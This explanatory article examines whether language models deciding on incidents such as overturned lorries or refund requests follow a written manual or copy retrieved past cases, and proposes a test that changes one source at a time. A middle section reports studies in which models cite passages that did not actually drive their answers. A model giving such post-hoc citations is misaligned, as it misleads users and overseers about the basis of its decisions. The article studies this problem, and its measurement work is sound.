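# Written procedures or past cases: which one a language model follows in a new situation, and how to find out

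## A model with a manual and a file of past cases

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, with each piece depending on all the text before it. Companies and researchers are trying out such models on work that involves deciding how to respond to an event, such as a refund request, an insurance claim, a sick patient, a road accident or a failing data centre. Staff who do this work often have a manual of procedures and a file of past cases. A procedure is a written rule or sequence of steps to use when stated conditions hold. A past case consists of the facts of an earlier event and the decision somebody made about it, called the recorded decision. A designer who uses a language model for this work will usually want to give it both the manual and the file.

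The manual and the past cases usually lead to the same decision, and then it matters little which one the model follows. But manuals go out of date, and staff make exceptions, some for good reasons and some out of habit. When the two conflict, a model that applies the written procedure will recommend something different from a model that copies past decisions. An operator who doesn't know which kind of model they have can't predict what it will do with an event that nobody has handled before.

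Such designs exist in several fields. *Automating the loop in traffic incident management on highway* (Cercola, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of one on Italian motorways. *ActionNex* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with both playbooks and a library of past outages, which Microsoft has piloted for outages of its Azure cloud service. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) lists two systems, MedResearcher-R1 and Deep-DxSearch, that search separately for clinical guidelines and similar patients.

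### The control room

In an invented example, a highway control room receives a report that a lorry carrying batteries has overturned. The manual's procedure for such a load is to close the road. In all three similar cases in the file, the operators kept one lane open. The control room's software passes the report to a language model, which has to recommend what to do.

### From report to recommendation

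The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write. A manual can run to hundreds of pages and a file of past cases to thousands of reports, too much to put into every prompt. The software therefore searches them first and copies in only what looks relevant, a step called retrieval.

The preparation happens before any lorry overturns. The software cuts the manual into passages and treats each past case as one unit. A separate program, an embedding model, turns each of these texts into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts about similar matters get vectors that point in similar directions. When the report arrives, the software turns it into a vector as well and compares it with all the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

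$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Passages and cases that score above a threshold go into the prompt, next to the report and a statement of the task, and the model writes its recommendation.

The search in the motorway system compares only the descriptions of events, with the operators' actions attached as data. A past case therefore reaches the prompt because its facts read like the new event, whether or not the decision was good. Similar wording is also a rough guide to the right decision. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied refund and claims requests under nine public policies. For each request, the case author wrote six near-copies, changing between one and five details. By that author's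 reading of the rules, three deserved approval and three denial.

How the search limits its results also matters, especially for unseen events. An event is familiar if the file holds a close past case and unseen if it doesn't, whether or not the manual covers it. If the search uses a similarity threshold, the prompt for an unseen event may contain manual passages but no cases. ActionNex instead retrieves a fixed number of the most similar outages, so its search always returns something, however remote. Some systems also search more than once. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) compares a version that retrieves manual passages once with one that can reason and search again before answering. In the second version, the model's intermediate reasoning partly determines which passages it sees.

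### Instructions and examples

Developers train language models to act on directions in the prompt, an ability known as instruction following. These directions can come from several parties and may conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also by OpenAI, explains that each instruction has a level of authority and that the model should give priority to the higher one when instructions conflict. Under the October 2025 edition of the spec (OpenAI, 2025), the model should obey users and developers except in certain categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer.

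The standing of a retrieved manual passage is less obvious. Under a rule in the first version of the Model Spec (2024), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the model should by default treat instructions inside quoted text, attached files and tool output as information. A retrieved line about closing the road is therefore not in itself a command. Its authority comes from another line in the prompt, where the designer directs the model to apply the manual. Yao and colleagues included such a line in their prompts: "Decide each request by applying the written criteria to the verified facts". If the designer leaves that line out, the model has not been told how much weight to give the manual.

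Language models can also pick up a task from examples, without retraining. A model given a few worked examples and then a new item tends to treat the new item the same way, which researchers call in-context learning or few-shot learning. A past case has the same form as a worked example, with facts followed by an outcome, and some designers explicitly ask the model to imitate past cases. *Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), for example, includes a sample instruction to suggest a treatment plan "based on similar historical cases". The control room's prompt therefore contains a procedure that the model can obey and three decisions that it can imitate, and the procedure conflicts with the decisions.

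### Why one prompt can give two decisions

A language model doesn't compute a single answer. At each step it computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and then it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. With scores $z_i$ and temperature $T$, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the probability of token $i$ as

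$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose a model can output only two tokens, APPROVE and DENY, and APPROVE scores 0.4 higher. The model approves about 60% of the time at temperature 1 and about 69% at temperature 0.5, and the rate approaches 100% as the temperature goes to zero. Many models write out their reasoning before the decision, so a token sampled early can change the rest of the text, including the decision.

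Even at temperature zero, a model can give different outputs for the same prompt. The chips that run it round their arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of operations, which can depend on what other requests the chip is processing at the time. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the resulting shifts in token probabilities in four models small enough to run on one chip. The shifts were significant for tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller for tokens close to 0 or 1, so this noise matters most where no next token was a near-certain choice.

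In one request from the study by Yao and colleagues, a customer wants a refund from Steam, a shop for computer games. The customer bought the game nine days earlier and played it for three hours, and an update then removed a mode that the shop had advertised. As the researchers paraphrase it, the policy guarantees a refund within 14 days of purchase and under two hours of play, and leaves all other requests to review. With the policy and no past cases in the prompt, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved this request in one of six tries. An event is borderline if a model that sees no past cases decides it sometimes one way and sometimes the other. We learn very little from a single run on a borderline event, and two runs with different outcomes don't show that anything in the prompt caused the difference.

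### What the model learned in training

The manual and the past cases are both sources, meaning things that the decision may depend on. A third source, which never appears in the prompt, is what the model learned in training, when its developer adjusted its internal numbers, the weights, on an enormous body of text. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls the knowledge in the weights "parametric memory" and uses "activation memory" for the information that the model takes from the prompt and holds only in temporary internal states.

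Text in the prompt often overrides training, though how often depends on the set-up. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put false sentences before factual questions, such as a wrong name before a question about who directed an obscure film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, the five models in the study followed the document in only 6% to 71% of cases, so a few words in the task description were enough to change which source prevailed. These were questions of fact, and the percentages can't be assumed to apply to decisions about roads.

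Jeripity Venkata could tell training and document apart only because they disagreed. In the control room, training and the manual probably agree. If the model recommends closing the road, it may have applied the procedure, but public text also contains plenty of reasons to close a road in this situation. NOAA's *Guide 147* (2024), the American emergency guide for lithium-ion batteries, calls for isolating a spill for at least 25 metres in all directions, and for 500 metres if a trailer is on fire. News reports describe closures after similar accidents. In July 2024 a lorry carrying lithium batteries overturned and burned on Interstate 15 between Los Angeles and Las Vegas, and Smart and Dewberry reported for CNN that a stretch of the highway was closed for 48 hours. ABC News' *Truck carrying lithium batteries sparks fire and snarls operations* describes another accident, which shut a bridge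 serving the Port of Los Angeles. It is hard to establish from outside whether a given model was trained on these pages, but a model that had never been given the control room's manual could quite plausibly make the same recommendation.

Keeping one lane open would be a more informative answer, since it contradicts the manual and matches the three past cases. A cautious operator might say this isn't proof either, and the Interstate 15 accident supports that caution.

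The Los Angeles Times' *Fiery crash, hazmat situation closes northbound I-15* (2024) reports that only the northbound side closed at first, and northbound traffic shared the southbound lanes. Public text therefore includes reports of partial closures too, and a model can give either answer to a borderline event by chance.

Agreement between sources is also common in real systems. Lin and colleagues print a simplified ActionNex prompt for an outage in which heat had shut down storage equipment. The prompt has a runbook line about verifying that conditions are stable before starting recovery, followed by two past outages in which staff restored cooling or stabilised the environment before they recovered the platform. If a model given this prompt recommends a staged recovery, we can't tell from the recommendation whether it relied on the runbook, the old outages or both.

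### Citing, driving and being right

Asking which source a model "used" combines three separate questions: which source the model cites, which one influences its decision, and which one is right. A source influences a decision to the extent that changing only that source changes the decision.

The Steam refund shows how citing and driving come apart. Yao and colleagues added three past cases to the prompt, all with the recorded decision DENY, and the model approved the request in none of six tries. They then changed the three recorded decisions to APPROVE and nothing else, and the model approved it in all six. In the approval that they quote, the model's stated reason mentions the similar past cases but also rests the refund on criterion 2 of the policy. That criterion stood in the prompt, word for word, when the model was denying the request. What moved the decision was the recorded decisions.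 (The policy may well have mattered too. Had it ruled out such refunds altogether, the past cases might have had much less effect.)

Citations to retrieved passages have the same weakness. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a model who played the Joker in a Batman film. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then pasted four words of the model's answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

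Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, distinguish between correct and faithful citations. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also influenced the claim. To test for influence, they replaced a fact throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and asked again. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify kept the original value, which was no longer in the passages and so must have come from training. The four larger models still cited a passage for nearly all of those claims. A control-room model that recommends closure and cites the right page of the manual could likewise have made its recommendation without being influenced by that page.

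Experiments on the model can't show whether the manual or the past cases are right. In the Steam example, the person who wrote the cases judged that all three past requests deserved denial, so the APPROVE entries that swayed the model were wrong under the policy. The policy gives no fixed answer for the new request. Manuals can also fall short. Cercola and colleagues remark that the procedures motorway operators train on often don't fully apply in practice. The three operators who kept a lane open may have seen that the batteries were intact, or they may have taken a risk and been lucky. A model that applies the manual faithfully will repeat its errors, and copying past decisions will sometimes give the right answer for reasons nobody wrote down.

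## How a model can apply a rule or copy a case

Two models can give the same answer for every past case in a file and still give different answers for the next one. In another invented example, the control room's file holds three accidents. Two lorries carrying gravel overturned, one in the rain and one on a dry day, and the operators kept a lane open both times. A lorry carrying batteries overturned on a dry day, and they closed the road. Now a lorry carrying batteries overturns in the rain.

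Under rule-based generalisation, a decision depends only on the features in the rule. The simplest rule that fits the three cases is to keep a lane open for gravel and close the road for batteries. Weather is not part of this rule, so a model that follows it closes the road after the new accident. Under exemplar-based generalisation, a decision depends on overall similarity to stored examples, and every feature counts. The new accident shares its weather with the first case, its load with the third, and nothing with the second. It is equally similar to the first case, where a lane stayed open, and the third, where the road was closed, so a model that generalises this way should recommend each about half the time.

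The rule about loads isn't written down, so the model has to work it out from the cases. "Rule-based" in this research therefore doesn't mean "follows the manual". A model could infer a rule that contradicts the manual and apply it strictly. It could also treat the manual's own illustrations as exemplars and go by whichever one most resembles the new event. The distinction between applying a rule and copying a case still matters for the manual, because a written procedure names only a few conditions. A model whose decisions also depend on other similarities to past cases won't apply such a procedure consistently, even with the text in its prompt.

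### Rules and exemplars in transformers

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave an abstract version of this puzzle to transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Each item had two features, the first either A or B and the second either X or W. The model saw AX and AW with one label and BW with another, and then had to label BX. A model that consistently chose BW's label was using a rule about the first feature, while one that split evenly between the two labels was comparing BX with the examples it had seen. An even split could also come from guessing, so the researchers included examples with a third label, which a guessing model would also pick.

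The result depended on whether the information was in the model's weights or in the prompt. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on artificial data. Models that had the three combinations in their training data labelled BX by the rule, while those given the combinations only in the prompt split evenly between the two labels. The researchers had first trained this second group to use examples in a prompt, with exercises that either strategy could solve, so they attribute the even split to a bias in transformers themselves.

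This lean would be a problem for a designer who puts past cases in a prompt and hopes that the model will pick up the reason behind them, but it was weaker in models that had learned from ordinary text. Chan and colleagues tested a language model with 70 billion parameters (weights), using colours and shapes as the features and nonsense words as the labels. The model already favoured colour over shape, so the researchers measured that preference separately, with examples in which neither feature was the better predictor, and counted only the shift away from it. The model shifted towards whichever feature predicted the label, which means it was partly rule-based. A model with 7 billion parameters was less rule-based, and one with 1 billion behaved almost exactly like the small transformers trained on artificial data. Making those transformers bigger didn't make them more rule-based, but training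 them on sequences that required the rule did. The researchers suggest that language is full of rule-like structure and that only larger models pick it up.

Later work has complicated those results. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compares giving a model information in the prompt with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. When the information was the same, learning from the prompt could generalise more flexibly, and fine-tuned models sometimes failed on simple reversals of what they had learned. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which a language model had to turn made-up adjectives such as "friquish" into nouns. The model seemed to do this by analogy with stored words rather than by using a grammatical rule. Neither result fits the simple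 view that weights hold rules and prompts hold exemplars.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) offers a reason why the findings vary so much. It treats training as a trade-off between how well a strategy predicts the training data and how simple it is. In three artificial settings, a formula based on this idea predicted the models' behaviour almost perfectly throughout training. If this extends to language models, the way they use examples will depend on the tasks in their training data and on how long they were trained.

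### Taking away the nearest examples

In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) removed from a model's training data the examples it might be copying. A model that answers 50 + 50 using nearby sums such as 49 + 50 should fail without them, while one that has learned to add should be unaffected.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 such sums. They left out a square block,

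$$T=\{(a,b): 40\le a\le 60,\; 40\le b\le 60\},$$

which contains 21 × 21 = 441 sums, and trained the model on the rest. As a control, they trained it on a random 70% of all the sums, and it then got every remaining sum right. With the block missing it had more training data than that, and it still failed towards the middle of the block, where no close example was left. Near the edges it did well. Similar holes appeared for other kinds of arithmetic and wherever in the table the researchers placed the block. When they shrank the block to a width of ten, so that every missing sum had neighbours in the training data, the hole disappeared.

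Having the model write out its working made it depend on familiar steps instead of familiar sums, so it still failed on some problems. Models that added digit by digit could do 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. The second sum requires the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, which no training example contained.

Hu and colleagues then tried teaching the rule itself. They put a short program for column addition in the prompt and fine-tuned models to recite each line before carrying it out. The training sums had one to five digits. After training on only 100 of them, GPT-3.5, a commercial model from 2023, got over 95% of 12-digit sums right. The smaller Llama-2-7B was trained on 150,000 and got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, compared with under 40% for models that had learned from worked steps without the rule. The remaining mistakes were mostly in carrying out the lines. The models always picked the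 right line of the program but sometimes, for instance, deleted two digits from a list instead of one.

This set-up resembles a model with a manual, except that the designer of a control-room system might not fine-tune the model. Hu and colleagues also gave models explicit rules in the prompt without fine-tuning. The rules helped somewhat on unfamiliar tasks but not on familiar ones.

Chan and colleagues found rule-based behaviour from information in the weights, while Hu and colleagues found the opposite, but they mean different things by a rule. Chan and colleagues count a model as following a rule if it ignores one of two features. Hu and colleagues require a procedure built from a limited set of basic steps that works on inputs of any size, which is much harder to learn. A procedure in a manual can be either kind. "Close the road if the load is batteries" resembles the first, and a ten-step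 recovery plan for a data centre resembles the second.

The models in these arithmetic experiments are long out of date, so the results don't show how well current models add. But later work supports the finding that models do arithmetic without a single general method. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) cites work by Nikankin and colleagues, who looked inside language models and found a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic, spread over many layers, instead of a single algorithm. It also argues that a model can explain a multiplication procedure very well and still multiply by brittle pattern matching. A model that states the control room's procedure correctly may therefore still fail to apply it.

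### Copying heads and task representations

A transformer keeps a vector for each token and updates it in a series of layers. Each layer of a large model has many attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. For each token, a head computes a weight for every earlier token and adds information from those tokens to the current token's vector in proportion to the weights.

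An induction head copies earlier patterns. When a piece of text recurs, the head raises the probability of whatever followed it the first time. If "keep one lane open" has followed "Decision:" three times, the head makes "keep one lane open" more likely after a fourth "Decision:". This requires no information about why the operators kept the lane open. A related type, the successor head, continues a series, for example by raising the probability of 4 after 1, 2 and 3.

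Other heads carry a representation of the task. The standard way to find them starts with a set of prompts for one task, such as naming capitals from the examples "Japan, Tokyo" and "Chile, Santiago". Researchers average each head's output over the prompts that the model answers correctly. Next they spoil the prompts by shuffling the answers, so that Japan may go with Santiago, and insert one head's average output at a time. If $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability of the correct answer $y$ after a spoiled prompt $\tilde p$, and $\bar a_j$ is the average output of head $j$, the head's score is

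$$s_j=f(\tilde p\mid a_j:=\bar a_j)[y]-f(\tilde p)[y].$$

A high score means that restoring this head's usual output makes the correct answer more likely again. A function vector is the sum of the top-scoring heads' average outputs. When researchers add this vector to the model's internal state in a prompt with no examples, the model still tends to perform the task, such as completing "Egypt" with "Cairo".

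This method can test whether an instruction and a set of examples put the model into the same state. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) applied it to about 50 simple tasks, once with examples and once with short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". The instructions also yielded working function vectors. In the best models, adding one of these vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% when the prompt contained neither instructions nor examples. But the top 20 heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions shared only seven heads in the Llama models with 3 billion parameters, and only four in those with 8 billion.

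Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that they carry different information. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit may come from making a larger change. Learning from examples seems to be the more basic ability. The heads for examples had higher scores, and they were already effective in models that had only been through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the OLMo 2 family, function vectors from instructions worked better after developers had trained the models on sample answers and on preferences between answers.

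If larger models work similarly, the manual and the past cases affect a decision through partly separate parts of the model. A developer could then strengthen the model's response to instructions without changing its response to cases, and someone who monitored only the heads for instructions could miss the influence of the cases. However, Davidson and colleagues say they can't rule out a common representation that their method failed to detect. In their experiments, the instruction and the examples also always called for the same task, so we can't tell from them which one a model would follow if the two conflicted.

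### Jumping between copying and doing the task

Examples can both convey a task and trigger copying, which sometimes lead to different answers. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, wrote test prompts to separate the two. One prompt has a row of small calculations whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the series gives the next number, and a model that calculates gives 8. Another prompt has several equations that all have the solution 83, followed by one whose solution is 16. This prompt most resembles a file in which every similar past case has the same recorded decision.

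The researchers ran such prompts on OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers published snapshots from the whole of pretraining. The snapshots switched back and forth between copying and doing the task, rather than moving gradually from one to the other. On the calculations with answers in a row, the version with 32 billion parameters got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The version with 7 billion parameters copied more often, and in a letter-counting test with repeated answers it stayed near 0% throughout pretraining. The larger model also switched back and forth, but on harder tests.

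Measurement noise is an unlikely explanation, because the same snapshots performed steadily on ten common benchmarks and a single further training step hardly changed their answers. Wen and colleagues think that circuits for copying and circuits for the task compete for limited room in the model, and that the most recent training data determine which prevail. In a small experiment on the calculation test, they trained one snapshot further on data chosen to favour either copying or the task, and the model settled into the intended behaviour. They name induction heads and function-vector heads as likely parts of the two circuits, but they tested only the model's answers, so the link to particular heads is still a hypothesis.

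Models are usually trained further before they are deployed, which may remove some of these differences but doesn't remove all of them. Wen and colleagues took one snapshot that had done well on their tests and one that had done badly, and gave both the same further training in mathematics. The better one then scored 36.3% on a set of hard science questions, and the other scored 29.8%. The jumps also differed from one dataset to the next. Results on two sets of film reviews with reversed labels had a correlation of only 0.43 across snapshots, although the tasks were practically identical. A model that resists copying in refund requests may therefore copy freely in insurance claims, and two versions of one model may also differ.

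### One bad example among good ones

Past cases can also disagree with each other. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) studied how much a single corrupted example harms a model's performance. In their main task, the model must work out which arithmetic operation an unknown symbol stands for. If the symbol means addition, the examples might include 2 ? 5 = 7 and 4 ? 4 = 8, and a corrupted example might be 3 ? 6 = 18, which fits multiplication. The four models tested had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and did no better than chance without examples.

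One corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. The harm persisted when seven of the eight examples were correct, and it varied with the position of the corrupted one. When the corruption turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the operation in the corrupted example in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B.

To find out where this happens, Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each operation in the model's internal vectors. The classifiers detected both the correct and the wrong operation in the middle layers. The researchers also converted the vectors at each layer into a prediction, as if the model had stopped there. These predictions showed no confidence in either operation until the late layers. In the latest layer shown in one example, one corrupted case lowered the probability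 of the correct operation from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised that of the wrong one from zero to 0.22. A model that ends up with the wrong rule may therefore also have picked up the right one.

Switching off a few of the heads that seemed responsible improved accuracy by up to 11% relative to the baseline, while switching off random heads reduced it. This supports a modest causal role for those heads. In Qwen3-4B, the improvement stayed below 2%.

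### People with a rule in front of them

People, too, can be swayed by a similar case even when they have a rule. In an experiment by the psychologists Allen and Brooks (1991), people sorted drawings of imaginary animals by an explicit rule. An animal with at least two of three features (six legs, an angular body, spots) was a Builder, and any other was a Digger. After practising on eight animals, they sorted eight new ones, each identical to an old one except for the spots. An animal with two legs, an angular body and spots is a Builder, but its twin without spots is a Digger. People were slower or less accurate with twins that had changed category than with twins that hadn't, although the rule gave a clear answer for every animal. Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, suspected flaws in the design, such as the order in which the rule listed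 the features. After they corrected these, the effect appeared only when they made the new animals look more like the old ones. Kovacs and Ashby (2022) also found that practice with a rule tied similar-looking items to a response and didn't make the abstract rule automatic. The parallel with language models is loose, however. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people and models differed sharply in how they extended a made-up verb to new sentences.

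### Events with no close case

The mechanisms should produce different behaviour when an event is new. Suppose a lorry spills a chemical that no past case mentions, but the manual has a procedure for it. A model that applies procedures should follow this one whether or not the file contains a similar case. Its errors should come from carrying out the steps, as in the long additions, so it should be more likely to make a mistake when a procedure has more steps.

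Exemplar-based comparison is of little use here because no past case closely resembles the spill. If the search returns three cases anyway, incidental resemblances such as the weather or the type of road could decide the recommendation. We would then expect recommendations to vary more than they do for familiar events, much as GPT-2 failed in the middle of the missing block.

Copying heads could produce a consistent answer where comparing exemplars produces an erratic one. They respond to repeated text, so if three cases very different from the new one all end in "keep one lane open", the model could still give that answer. In the equations with the solution 83, the earlier examples were also irrelevant to the last answer.

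Task representations are harder to reason about, but Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, provide a mathematical model. They treat learning from a prompt as inference about which familiar task the prompt belongs to. Take two candidate tasks, $t$ and $t^*$, an instruction $i$, a new event $x$, and $N$ examples with facts $x_n$ and outcomes $y_n$. Under their assumptions, Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two tasks as

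$$\log\frac{P(t\mid \text{prompt})}{P(t^*\mid \text{prompt})}=\log\frac{\pi(t)}{\pi(t^*)}+\log\frac{p(i\mid t)}{p(i\mid t^*)}+\log\frac{p(x\mid t)}{p(x\mid t^*)}+\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{p(x_n,y_n\mid t)}{p(x_n,y_n\mid t^*)},$$

where $\pi$ is how common each task was in training. The instruction contributes one term and every example adds another, so an instruction that favours closure by 20 to 1 would narrowly lose to three cases that each favour an open lane by 3 to 1. The terms for the examples don't depend on how similar those examples are to the new event. On this account, remote cases should pull as hard as close ones, which is the opposite of what exemplar comparison predicts. (This is an extrapolation. Tong and colleagues prove results about instructions that are unfamiliar to the model, and a clear instruction that contradicts the examples is a different matter.)

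Their theory also covers tasks that were absent from a model's training. A model can still perform such a task by following a plan made of familiar steps, though the errors from each step add up. Tong and colleagues assume that somebody supplies the plan, and a manual often provides one. So a good procedure could be most useful for an event that appears in neither the file of past cases nor the model's training, if the model can carry out each step.

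The conditions in these experiments differ greatly from those in a working control room. The tasks are short and have one correct answer, while a refund or a road closure may call for judgement. Most of the models are small, and many of the tests record an immediate answer from a model that would do better if it could reason first. Most importantly, the experiments of Chan, Hu, Davidson, Wen, Jiao and their colleagues don't set a written rule against contrary past cases in one prompt. They are good evidence that transformers can copy, infer rules and carry several candidate rules at once. I would rely on them much less to judge how often each of these decides the outcome in a deployed system.

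Making a model larger probably isn't enough to stop it from copying past cases. The larger models that Chan, Wen and their colleagues tested relied less on copying, but the recorded decisions still influenced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the Steam refund case. The model may have copied the word APPROVE, or it may have inferred from three lenient decisions that the shop is lenient. It is unclear which happened, because both would produce the same approvals.

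## Designing a test that changes one source at a time

To find out whether a model follows the manual or the past cases, the tester needs a situation in which the two explanations predict different decisions. Collecting more decisions that both explanations predict won't help. The tester creates such a situation by changing either the manual or the past cases and leaving the rest of the prompt alone, then checks whether the model's decisions change. A control room can run this test with its own software and without access to the model's internals, because it only requires sending slightly different prompts many times and counting the answers.

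### The event and the outcome

The tester writes one report of an event and uses it word for word in every prompt, with the same model and settings. The search results also have to stay fixed. If the software searches again for every prompt, an edit to the manual can change which passages come back, so that the prompts differ in more than the edit. It is safer to run the search once, save the results and paste the saved text into each prompt.

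The instruction "apply the manual" makes no sense in a prompt that has no manual. If the tester includes it only when the manual is present, the test measures their combined effect. A line such as "use the procedures and past cases below, if there are any" can stay the same in every version of the prompt.

Borderline events are best for a first test. If a model recommends closure every time without seeing any source, no source can raise the rate. Yao and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decide 310 candidate requests four times each and kept the 65 that it approved at least once and denied at least once. This filter is coarse, because a request that the model approves only 10% of the time still has about a one in three chance of passing. The Steam refund passed, although the model rarely approved it in later tries. The tester should therefore measure the starting rate again in the main test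 rather than reuse the runs that selected the event.

The outcome should be something a program can count, such as whether the model recommends closing the road. This is easy if the prompt asks for the decision in a fixed field, but some replies still won't fit. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) studied which of several conflicting instructions a model follows. Their code sorted replies by the instruction they followed, with separate categories for replies that gave two answers, took no action or did something nobody had asked for. They reported each instruction's share of the replies that followed a single instruction.

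A share of clear decisions can mislead if one version of the prompt produces many more unclassifiable replies than another. Suppose that in 100 runs a model recommends closing the lane 30 times, keeping it open 30 times, and asking a supervisor 40 times. Closure then accounts for 50% of the clear decisions but 30% of all replies. Either figure can be useful, but the tester should choose one beforehand and report how many replies to each version were unclassifiable.

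### Four arms

The basic design has four versions of the prompt, called arms: one with no source, one with only the manual, one with only the past cases, and one with both. The tester runs each arm many times and compares how often the model recommends closure in each.

Mixing the arms is better than finishing one before starting the next, because a provider may update the model during the test. Yao and colleagues would have found it hard to notice an update, because the replies they received from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash included the model's name but not a dated version.

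Suppose the test gives these (invented) results for the overturned lorry with batteries, where the manual calls for closure and the past cases for an open lane:

| Arm | Runs that recommend closure |
|---|---|
| No source | 50% |
| Manual only | 90% |
| Past cases only | 10% |
| Both | 30% |

The 50% in the first row reflects the model's training and the report itself. Nobody can remove what a model learned in training, so this arm is the closest the test comes to measuring its effect. Adding only the manual raises the rate by 40 percentage points, and adding only the past cases lowers it by 40. If these effects added up, the rate with both would be 50%. It is 30%, so the past cases have more influence than the manual when the model sees both.

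### Dividing the change between the sources

Adding both sources lowers the closure rate by 20 points, from 50% to 30%. Each source's share of this change depends on which one we add first. The manual raises the rate by 40 points if we add it first (from 50% to 90%), but by only 20 if we add it after the past cases (from 10% to 30%). The past cases lower the rate by 40 points if we add them first (from 50% to 10%), and by 60 if we add them after the manual (from 90% to 30%).

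The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, settles this by averaging a source's contribution over both orders. Let $r_0$ be the closure rate with no source, $r_M$ the rate with the manual, $r_C$ the rate with the past cases and $r_{MC}$ the rate with both. The Shapley values are

$$\phi_M=\tfrac12\big[(r_M-r_0)+(r_{MC}-r_C)\big]=\tfrac12(40+20)=30,$$

$$\phi_C=\tfrac12\big[(r_C-r_0)+(r_{MC}-r_M)\big]=\tfrac12(-40-60)=-50.$$

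The manual therefore contributes +30 points and the past cases −50, which add up to the total change of −20. This always works. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026), which uses Shapley values to compare search methods, states the general rule that they add up to the difference between having every contributor and having none. (The two orders are only steps in the calculation. They have nothing to do with whether the manual comes before the past cases in the prompt.)

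Each added source doubles the number of arms. Two sources need four arms, three need eight, and ten separate passages would need 1,024. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which computes Shapley values for individual documents, therefore describes the full calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents.

A Shapley value is an average, so it can hide effects that cancel out. If the manual raised closures by 40 points on its own but lowered them by 40 when past cases were present, its Shapley value would be zero, even though the manual mattered in both situations. A tester should therefore always report the four rates as well.

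### When the manual and the past cases agree

Now suppose that the operators closed the road in all three past cases, as the manual prescribes. Suppose also that the model recommends closure 10% of the time with neither source, and 90% of the time with the manual alone, the past cases alone, or both.

Removing one source at a time from the full prompt, which researchers call leave-one-out, can miss the influence of two sources when either is enough on its own. Here, the rate stays at 90% if we remove only the manual or only the past cases, but drops to 10% if we remove both. Leave-one-out therefore shows no effect for either source. Shapley values average each source's contribution over both orders of adding them. Each source contributes 80 points if we add it first and nothing if we add it second, so each has a value of 40.

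The same problem occurs wherever contributors overlap. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides credit among AI programs that work together, and considers a team in which every program has an identical copy. Removing any one program changes nothing because its copy does the same work. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) reports the same failure when leave-one-out is applied to text in a prompt.

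However, the equal values of 40 don't show that the model relied equally on both sources. A model that follows the manual whenever it has one, and past cases only when it doesn't, would produce exactly these four rates. So would a model that does the reverse. Both sources could also influence every decision, with 90% being the highest rate possible. No arm in this test can separate these possibilities, because the manual and the past cases never conflict.

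### The swap test

The swap test makes the manual and the past cases disagree by reversing one of them and leaving the rest of the prompt alone. Either the manual's instruction changes from "close the road" to "keep one lane open", or the decisions recorded in the past cases change in the same way. The length, headings and layout of the prompt hardly change, so they are unlikely to explain a difference in the results.

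For the event on which the sources agree, suppose the tester tries all four combinations and gets these closure rates:

| | Past cases: road closed | Past cases: lane open |
|---|---|---|
| Manual: close the road | 90% | 30% |
| Manual: keep one lane open | 70% | 10% |

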